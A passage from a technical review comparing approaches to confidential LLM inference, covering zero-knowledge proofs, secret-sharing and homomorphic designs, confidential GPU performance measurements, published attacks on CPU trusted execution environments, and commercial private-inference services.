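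*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) notes that people often confuse two properties of such proofs. A succinct proof is short, and checking it usually takes much less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs used to produce it, such as the weights. Neither property hides the prompt from the server that generates the proof.

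Generating the proof is the slow part. Chen and colleagues compared VeriAttn, whose TEE checks the GPU's attention results, with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system for language models. On Llama-3 8B, zkLLM took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn, both to process a prompt and to generate each token. VeriAttn was slower than an unprotected GPU, so zkLLM's slowdown relative to ordinary inference is even greater.

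In return, zkLLM's client needs no trusted hardware and has a negligible chance of accepting a false proof, whereas VeriAttn tolerates small errors. A proof may therefore be worthwhile for an occasional audit or a high-value decision, but the delay is too long for ordinary conversation.

### Otak uses TEEs only to prepare keys

Some systems combine cryptography with a TEE. Otak, by Nawaz and colleagues, runs on two clouds, Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS, and hides both the client's data and the model's weights from them. It assumes that the two providers follow the protocol and do not collude.

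Otak replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing. Suppose both servers know the masked number *x* + *r*, but neither knows *x* or *r*. They need to subtract *r* and then apply ReLU. Function secret sharing splits this function into two keys, neither of which reveals *r* on its own. Each server applies its key to *x* + *r*, and the two results add up to ReLU(*x*). This avoids having to remove the mask after ReLU, which simple subtraction can't do, and it reduces ReLU traffic by a factor of 460. *FuseFSS* (2026) applies the same technique to transformers.

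Whoever creates the keys knows *r*. Otak has TEEs create them before any data arrives, and the TEEs never handle the data or the weights. Each cloud has TEEs from three vendors, which generate the keys jointly, so an attacker who breaks one vendor's TEEs at both clouds still can't learn the masks. The TEEs run under 1,300 lines of code, while earlier systems that relied on TEEs ran about 15 to 29 times as many inside them.

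Otak cost 5.4 to 385 times less per inference than earlier two-server systems, counting both processor time and network traffic. Nawaz and colleagues tested it on image and speech networks as large as ResNet-32. They acknowledge that running a network in a TEE is cheaper than using purely cryptographic methods. Otak is mainly of interest to clients who do not want to depend on any single chip maker.

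### Bifrost encrypts only what the GPU receives

Homomorphic encryption is slow partly because of bootstrapping, which a TEE can avoid by decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting it again. *Toward Scalable Fully Homomorphic Encryption Through Light Trusted Computing Assistance* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) does this in an SGX enclave.

*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models. The GPU multiplies CKKS ciphertexts by the weights. The TEE decrypts the results, computes the non-linear functions, manages the key-value cache and encrypts the next inputs. A variant, Bifrost+, processes the whole prompt inside the TEE and uses the GPU's computation on encrypted data only to generate the answer.

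Bifrost's projected latency for Llama-3 8B is 283 seconds, about a tenth that of Euston, a purely cryptographic system. In tests with GPT-2 and a small Qwen model, Bifrost+ produced the first token 15 to 53 times as fast as encrypted systems. Much of this gain comes from processing the prompt unencrypted in the TEE instead of encrypted on the GPU.

Bifrost has an advantage over masking because the TEE never has to prepare or store corrections. But Tramèr and Boneh's objection to homomorphic encryption still seems to apply, because a TEE that can decrypt the data could also do the multiplication. The server processor from the earlier comparison could do the weight layers' arithmetic for about 24,000 tokens of Llama-3 8B in 283 seconds. So Bifrost makes encrypted inference faster, but there is no clear reason to prefer it to a TEE alone.

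*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) keeps the data homomorphically encrypted throughout and uses trusted hardware only to ensure that the server runs the right program. A side channel in that hardware could not reveal the data. The client also gains an integrity guarantee that homomorphic encryption alone lacks, but the computation is still just as slow.

### The approaches side by side

The costs below come from different models and machines, so they show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

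| Approach | What the client must trust | What leaks | Guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (Fan and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | The encryption, and the server to follow the protocol | Prompt length | Input privacy | Llama-3 8B: 366 seconds for 128 tokens of prompt, about 5 minutes per generated token |
| Gazelle | The encryption, and the server to follow the protocol | Some details of the network's structure, to the client | Input privacy | 3.5 seconds and 300 MB per small image |
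| Otak | Two clouds not to collude, and two of three TEE vendors | The network's structure | Input privacy, weight secrecy | 5.4 to 385 times cheaper than earlier two-server systems |
| zkLLM | The proof system | The input, to the server | Integrity | About 100 times VeriAttn's latency |
| VeriAttn | The TEE | The input and weights, to the GPU | Integrity | 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as the TEE alone for 6,000-token prompts |
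| Slalom | The TEE | The weights, to the GPU | Input privacy, integrity | VGG16: 10.7 times as fast as the enclave alone, without preparation |
| SpliTEE | The TEE, and the GPU's owner to follow the protocol | The weights and noisy activations, to the GPU | Approximate input privacy | 8.4 times the unprotected GPU's time |
| Bifrost | The TEE and the encryption | Only ciphertexts of the activations, to the GPU | Input privacy | Llama-3 8B: 283 seconds, projected |
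| Whole model in a CPU TEE | The TEE | Whatever side channels reveal | Input privacy, weight secrecy, integrity | 10 to 27 times the unprotected GPU's time, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues measured |

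## Running the whole model in a confidential virtual machine

A CPU TEE can run a whole model without masks or corrections, but it is slow without a GPU. A confidential GPU removes that drawback because the client can trust it with unencrypted data. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept the feature in Blackwell chips such as the B200. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the version in the newer Rubin generation as the third.

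The GPU can protect a workload only together with a confidential virtual machine (VM), which contains the operating system, the GPU driver, the serving software and the model.

### The path of one request

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example rents a server with an H100. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the protection works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted traffic. A request goes through these steps:

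1. The GPU starts up and loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. A firewall then shuts the server's owner out of the GPU's protected memory and almost all of its control registers.
2. The GPU and its driver inside the VM agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. Software in the VM attests the GPU. It checks the GPU's signed report against a chain of certificates that ends with NVIDIA, and compares the fingerprints of the firmware with NVIDIA's reference values.
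4. The hospital attests the VM and the GPU together. If both pass, it sends the key to its encrypted model, and later its scans.
5. The VM decrypts a scan in its private memory, which the GPU cannot read. The driver therefore encrypts the scan again with a shared key and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of memory that both sides can reach.
6. The GPU fetches the encrypted scan over the bus, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected memory. A counter that changes with every transfer stops the owner from replaying old data.
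7. The GPU runs every layer on the unencrypted numbers, including the non-linear functions.
8. The GPU encrypts the result and returns it through a staging buffer. The VM decrypts it and sends it to the hospital over their secure connection.

Steps 5 and 6 are partly an inference, because the software that moves a program's data to the GPU is closed source.

The weights cross the bus only once, when the model is loaded into GPU memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured encrypted copies at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. At those speeds, Llama-3 8B would take roughly two to five seconds to load with two bytes per weight. The key-value cache also stays in GPU memory, so generating a token moves very little data over the bus.

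### What changes in the software, and whom the client must trust

Programs written for NVIDIA GPUs run without modification. The operator needs a confidential VM and a suitable driver, and has to encrypt the VM's disk, which TDX does not do automatically. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and timing in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

This arrangement is meant to provide input privacy, weight secrecy and integrity. But the client must trust the hardware and firmware of two manufacturers, the GPU driver, the VM's operating system and the serving software. That is much more than with Slalom, whose trusted part is a small program in an enclave.

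The client may also have to trust whoever administers the VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a cloud administrator using Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs on many servers, can enter a running confidential VM with one command and read its data.

Their system, EnclaveX, releases decryption keys only to a program whose fingerprint matches the client's policy. It also turns off the functions of the VM's operating system that copy out a program's memory. EnclaveX had no measurable effect on the speed of a language model. Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the program added 0.015 seconds. The test machine was a pre-production model, so Schambach and colleagues skipped one signature check. They also ignored some of the GPU's measurements, because their verification software did not fully support the H200. EnclaveX still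 relies on the VM's operating system, so an administrator who found a flaw in that operating system might get around the protection.

### The cost on a CPU

When a model runs without a GPU, the TEE adds little to the running time. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared Llama 2 inside and outside a TEE on the same Intel server processors, which have built-in circuits for multiplying matrices called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). The reported overhead of SGX and TDX was under 10% for throughput and under 20% for latency. For the 7-billion-parameter model on a single processor, the overhead was 4.8 to 6.2% with SGX and 5.5 to 10.7% with TDX.

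Part of TDX's overhead comes from using a virtual machine, which added 1.8 to 5.4% even without protection. Most of the rest seems to come from encrypting memory. The overhead shrinks when the processor does more arithmetic for each number it fetches, as it does with larger batches.

Spreading the model over two processors raised TDX's overhead to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's to 230%. The overhead rose because the processors have to encrypt everything they send each other, and because the TEE software did not follow instructions to keep data in the memory nearest the processor that uses it. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors and did not meet the study's target of 200 milliseconds per token.

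These percentages don't include the larger slowdown from running without a GPU, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues put at a factor of 13 for a small model. A CPU can still be cheaper for light use. At cloud rental prices, generating text with the 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as in TDX when the server handled one request at a time. The difference disappeared at a batch size of 128.

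### Conflicting measurements on GPUs

Published throughput losses for confidential GPUs range from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of 4 to 8% for Llama 2 7B on a rented H100.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, also rented a single H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they report losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, relative to the slower, confidential machine. Relative to the unprotected machine, the baseline used in the other H100 study, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

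They also report that the first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. Even without protection, the average wait for Mistral-7B was about 280 seconds, so requests were clearly queuing. The extra delay therefore mostly reflects the lower capacity, and might be different on a lightly loaded server. In a second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, Qwen3 reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without.

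Schambach and colleagues measured an even greater slowdown on an H200, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. They report a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. The time between tokens rose by 74% and 35% respectively, which suggests that the throughput overheads are again relative to the confidential machine. If so, throughput was 39% lower than on the unprotected machine for single requests and 26% lower for batches of 64.

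Asad and Grunseid's results for the B200 cover almost the whole range. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, so they have an interest in low figures. But they also published the high ones, and ran every test with and without protection on the same machine:

| Study | GPU and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4 to 8% |
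| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | About 26 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200, Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

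NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, similarly puts confidential performance at 98% of normal. The GPU's arithmetic seems unaffected. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from another company that sells confidential computing, reports 99.8% of normal speed for matrix products on a B300. The slowdown occurs where data and commands enter or leave the GPU.

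### A fixed cost for every command

The CPU controls the GPU by sending it a stream of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it, because the command channel is encrypted too. The added delay of about 12 microseconds is the same for small and large calculations.

A language model needs many commands to generate each token. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B answered eight requests at once on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Each step, which produced one token per request, took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so throughput fell by a third. At 12 microseconds per command, the 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to about 190 commands, close to the 185 or so that vLLM sends per step. If the unprotected step had taken 45 milliseconds, as it might with a larger model or batch, the same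 delay would have reduced throughput by only about 5%.

This probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on a very fast GPU, so the fixed overhead took up a large share of each step's time, and the performance loss shrank as the batch grew. Fixed overhead doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two H100 studies, which both used a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went.

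Software can avoid most of the overhead with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of operations that the GPU runs after a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of a language model with 181 commands. Protection increased the program's running time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the program sent the commands one by one, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it used a graph. The first increase is about 20 microseconds per command, so the figure of 12 microseconds is a minimum.

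Reading results back causes a further delay. Serving software normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for this copy. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%.

Asad and Grunseid solved this by moving the copy to a separate thread, which reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Their main figure of under 1% comes from a 72-billion-parameter model, where any fixed delay would be a smaller share of each longer step. Comparing that figure with the 34 to 39% for Qwen3-8B therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of the fix. Standard serving software did not yet include the fix.

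In future, the GPU may be able to read the VM's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Intel and AMD have designed processor features for this, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers in early 2026.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a second overhead when a model is too large for one GPU. Such a model is usually divided by tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU part of every weight matrix. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results in every layer over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small one from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

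The effect on a language model depends on how much of its time goes to such transfers. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts. The loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 1 to 4% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data during prefill but little per token during decoding, which spends most of its time reading memory. With four GPUs instead of eight, the loss for long answers fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the server kept 94% of its throughput.

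Connections between servers are a bigger problem. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through the network hardware, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both CPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB a second for this route on H100 systems, compared with 40 GB without protection.

Training needs more communication than inference, so it slows down more. On eight B200s, running in a confidential virtual machine increased the time for a training step of a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. For a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the increase was 11%. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. These models are about 300 times as large as the biggest image classifier trained with the split designs.

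With FP8, a one-byte number format, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer. The unprotected step was slightly slower in FP8, at 14.5 seconds, so Asad and Grunseid's figures don't support their explanation that shorter calculations make communication a larger share of each step.

### Unencrypted memory and closed designs

The GPU computes on unencrypted data. The H100 also keeps data unencrypted in the GPU's main memory, whereas a CPU TEE encrypts everything it stores in memory. Gu and colleagues point out that the H100's memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe its tiny connections, with a high risk of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against this attack.

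Newer GPUs may also leave their memory unencrypted, although *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100, a close relative of the B200, encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted, but their detailed list of encrypted channels covers only the bus, the commands and NVLink.

The connections between H100s are easier to reach. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. It leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, so a client has to trust that nobody taps those connections inside the server.

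Outsiders also struggle to check NVIDIA's design, because most of the firmware and much of the driver are secret. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what they are all for.

Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but not the labels around them. The server's owner can track which commands are active, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. None of this exposed a prompt or a weight. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

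Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 51 TEE designs for GPUs and similar chips and concluded that most require the client to trust a substantial amount of code.

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental AI chip that does not need a trusted CPU. A compiler fixes every step in advance, so no driver controls the computation while it runs. Protection slowed training by less than 5%. The chip keeps its working data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, which an attacker cannot easily tap. Holding all of Llama-3 8B in on-chip memory would take about 18 such chips, and the prototype did not encrypt the links between them.

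### Physical attacks on the CPU

So far the most damaging attacks have targeted the CPU TEE rather than the GPU. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. It sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

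This is enough to steal a signing key. To produce a signature, a program typically builds a table of numbers and looks up entries according to the digits of its secret key. An attacker can work out those digits by matching the encrypted lookups with the encrypted table. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key behind Intel's attestation this way, from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could make any computer pass as a genuine SGX or TDX machine.

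The confidential GPU then offered no protection either, because the attackers presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU workloads without any TEE while passing every check. In the hospital's case, the server's owner could receive the model and the scans unprotected. The attackers also used the device to extract secret keys from programs in a confidential VM on AMD's newest server processors.

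Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel repeats its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that users cannot realistically wait for new hardware.

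Some attacks do not require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation key.

Split execution has these weaknesses too, because it relies on a CPU TEE, and a forged attestation would lead the client to send its data to the attacker. The desktop version of SGX on which Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted data differently at every write. Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow.

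Clients can reduce the risk by checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now require proof that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks keep out strangers who run rigged machines at home. But a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company must still trust that company to control who can open them.

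## Why deployments run the whole stack instead

Several companies now offer AI services designed to keep prompts secret from whoever operates the servers. In the designs they have published, the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) computes on real data, and the companies rely on protected hardware and checked software to prevent that data from leaking.

### What private inference services use

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. MacRumors (2026) reported that the service had run only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced an extension to Google Cloud, which uses TDX virtual machines, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

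Apple supplements confidential computing with other protections. It treats every component, from the firmware to the application, as something users must trust, and says it will publish all the binaries for inspection. A tamper-evident ledger lists every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's signature should not be enough to pass attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

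Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models. Its front-end servers run in SEV-SNP virtual machines, but the models run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google calls the TPU machines a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". They run only attested software, and administrators cannot open a command line on them. In the first release, Google's own systems checked the servers' attestation and gave approved servers a key that users' devices recognise. An outside firm audited the design, and Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

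Other companies sell businesses confidential inference or the machines to run it on. Microsoft rents confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, which customers tried for transcribing speech and detecting unusual events in video. NEAR AI runs every request to its cloud service on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential hardware, and names the browser maker Brave and the Government of Bermuda among its users. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the same combination for the company's encrypted model service.

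| Service | Protection on the CPU | Accelerator that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Google Cloud | Intel TDX | NVIDIA confidential GPU |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP | Google's hardened TPU |
| Azure confidential VMs with H100 | AMD confidential VM | NVIDIA confidential GPU |
| NEAR AI Cloud | Intel TDX | NVIDIA confidential GPU |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Confidential VM, such as TDX or SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential GPU |

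None of these companies describes masking activations for an untrusted GPU. The closest commercial case is STIP, the scheme with shuffled weights, which Yuan and colleagues used in their own service for three months. A company could be using split execution without announcing it, for example inside a phone app.

### A design for accelerators without a TEE

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research, rather than a product, for accelerators that lack full support for confidential computing. Split execution addresses the same situation. A small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine, where it decrypts the prompt, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the result. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without affecting security. The loader accepts only programs that a secure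 build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

This design divides the software into trusted and untrusted parts, but the accelerator receives the real prompt and weights. Anthropic says the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established. Until they are, it relies on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. Slalom's masks would protect prompts on the accelerator even from those providers.

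Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives two ways to include an accelerator. The accelerator can have its own TEE, or the designer can attach it to the CPU's TEE so that nothing else on the machine can reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the second is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Neither uses masking. They conclude that inference requires fully decrypted data because homomorphic encryption is too slow, but they do not discuss masking in that argument.

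### The options on one scale

The measurements from earlier sections can all be expressed as a slowdown, the time a task takes divided by the time it takes on an unprotected GPU. For example, a 39% loss of throughput is a slowdown of 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6.

| Setup | Time relative to an unprotected GPU | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on a CPU with TDX | 14 | Llama-3.2-3B, batches of 15 |
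| Split execution with Gaussian masks | 8.4 | The same |
| Confidential GPU, standard software | 1.04 to 1.6 | Models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on an H100, H200 or B200 |
| Confidential GPU, modified software | 1.01 to 1.07 | A 72-billion-parameter model on a B200 |

The results come from different models and hardware, so small differences in this table mean little. The first two figures are average times per prompt for a small model in a research prototype. The confidential GPU figures mostly measure the throughput of optimised serving software, and better engineering could make split execution faster too. But even the worst result for a confidential GPU is about five times better than the result for split execution.

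Batan Arachchige and colleagues also timed the split without any masks, and it still took nearly eight times as long as the GPU alone, so faster masking would not close this gap. A faster GPU would widen it, to about 16 times if the GPU's speed doubled and nothing else changed, because most of the split version's time goes to the TEE and to moving data.

In 2018 nobody could buy a trusted GPU, so Slalom was the best option available, even with a slowdown of at least five times.

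### More memory and a trusted GPU

Early enclaves had too little memory for a large model, which was one reason to leave the weights on the GPU. That limit has largely disappeared because confidential virtual machines can have terabytes of protected memory, according to Chen and colleagues.

Slalom kept most of its speed-up even outside SGX, so memory was never the main reason for splitting. More memory let a CPU TEE run a large model, but not quickly.

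Confidential GPUs solved the speed problem, and of the proposed causes, this one has the best evidence, which comes from measurements of their overhead. The timing also fits, since the speech recogniser Whisper became the first model that Azure offered as a managed service with confidential computing in 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*.

Confidential GPUs are at most part of the explanation. Apple started its service on its own chips, and Google used TPUs it had hardened. Both companies control their hardware, so they could secure the entire machine. Anthropic does not own all the machines it uses, but it also chose to trust more of the system instead of masking the data. These choices suggest that engineers find splitting unattractive even without a confidential GPU. This is an inference, because the three companies don't compare their designs with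 masking when they describe them.

### The change from convolutions to attention

Attention makes splitting slower. Chen and colleagues timed a plain split of Llama-3 8B's attention, with the matrix products on the GPU and softmax in the TEE. As the prompt grew from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, softmax and the transfer of attention data came to dominate the time. The two processors also took turns, so one was often idle.

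A confidential virtual machine also has to copy data through an intermediate buffer, which slows transfers. Chen and colleagues cite tests with TDX in which these transfers reached only 50 to 75% of the speed of direct transfers.

But attention matters most for long texts, and SpliTEE was slow even with prompts of about 100 tokens. Slalom was slow on VGG16, which has no attention. Splitting was therefore already at a disadvantage, and the move to language models made it worse.

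### Rewriting the inference software

Running the whole stack lets a company keep its existing software. NVIDIA advertises its confidential GPUs with the phrase "No Code Changes". *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that TDX was considerably easier to use than SGX, especially for complex programs. Intel's original development kit for SGX required programmers to divide an application into secure and insecure parts by hand. Gramine, a compatibility layer, now avoids most of that work, but it slows down considerably when a program needs an operating system function that Gramine doesn't fully support.

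A split design needs changes inside the model as well. Developers must decide where each operation runs, prepare masks of the right size and write the code that passes data between the processors. For SpliTEE, Batan Arachchige and colleagues had to work out mathematically how much the inputs of each offloaded operation can vary. A new type of layer would need a new analysis. Anthropic's loader, by contrast, does not depend on the model's architecture.

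Splitting probably also conflicts with three techniques that make serving software fast:

- **Fused operations.** A single GPU program can compute attention scores, softmax and the weighted average in turn, keeping the intermediate numbers in the chip's fastest memory. If the TEE computes softmax, the scores have to leave the GPU.
- **Recorded commands.** SpliTEE's GPU has to wait for the TEE several times in every block, so a CUDA graph could cover only a few operations at a time.
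- **Batching.** When a GPU generates text for many users together, it reads each weight once for all of them. The TEE cannot share its work in this way, because every token needs its own masks, corrections and non-linear functions.

These conflicts follow from how the software works, but the tests of SpliTEE and VeriAttn did not measure their overhead separately. We can also only infer how much the extra programming work influenced companies, though it very likely had some effect.

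### Protecting weights and prompts together

A confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU can hide both the prompt from the model's owner and the weights from the user. NVIDIA has published a design for companies that want to run someone else's proprietary model on their own premises. In this design, the model provider delivers encrypted weights into a confidential virtual machine that the customer controls. The customer never receives the unencrypted weights, and the provider cannot access the customer's data unless the customer allows it.

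Few split designs offer both guarantees. Slalom and SpliTEE expose the weights, and Goten needs three servers that do not cooperate.

Some companies want to protect both user data and model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate goals that one system can meet. They also cite a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models whose theft would be dangerous. This reason does not apply to a provider running a model whose weights anyone can download. Such a provider has only the prompts to protect, so Slalom's approach would be sufficient in principle.

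### Are confidential GPUs scarce?

Recent papers on split execution often justify it by the shortage of confidential GPUs. Batan Arachchige and colleagues write that NVIDIA's technology is available only on "one, very high-end commercial GPU". Saini and colleagues also mention limited availability, and Chen and colleagues say such GPUs are not yet widely available on commodity hardware.

The claim about a single GPU is out of date, since several generations of NVIDIA chips now have the feature. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card, on Google Cloud. Google offers them in every region that has the ordinary version. Customers can rent them on demand, reserve them, or use spare capacity that Google may take back at short notice. Google also made Hopper GPUs generally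 available in Confidential Space, its service that lets organisations analyse data together without showing it to each other.

A hospital that is willing to rent a server in a large cloud no longer has to split its model for lack of a trusted GPU. However, preview services are unfinished, and a region that offers these machines may not have one available.

The narrower claim by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. The available confidential GPUs are data-centre products. Many companies already own GPUs without this feature, and small providers near their users often have a mixture of cheaper cards. Batan Arachchige and colleagues also reasonably note that limited public specifications make NVIDIA's design hard to analyse, though this affects trust in the GPUs rather than their supply.

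### Where splitting still has a use

Someone with a CPU TEE and an ordinary GPU can still run faster by splitting the computation, if SpliTEE's weaker privacy is acceptable. VeriAttn only checks results, and it works with any GPU, which could be useful in the networks of small, independent providers that Chen and colleagues have in mind, where users have little reason to trust each operator.

Split designs could also be used on phones, cars and robots. Saini and colleagues point out that some of these devices must respond immediately and cannot depend on a remote server. A confidential virtual machine in a data centre doesn't help those devices. But their vendors mainly want to hide their weights, and split designs have the worst record on this guarantee. TEESlice is more promising, but only for models that developers build around a public model from the start. For models on a company's own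 premises, NVIDIA's design now competes directly with split designs, provided the company buys suitable servers.

Splitting can also reduce the amount of software the client has to trust, as Slalom does with its small enclave program. Newer split designs lose much of this advantage because they run in TDX virtual machines. Anthropic's loader also has a small trusted part, but this depends on trusting the accelerator.

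Finally, masks protect the prompt from the GPU's manufacturer. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that TEEs shift trust to companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA rather than removing the need for it. With one-time masks, a flaw or backdoor in the GPU would reveal nothing about the prompt, and Freivalds' check would catch false results. The client must still trust the CPU's maker, so masking helps only clients who worry more about the GPU than the CPU.
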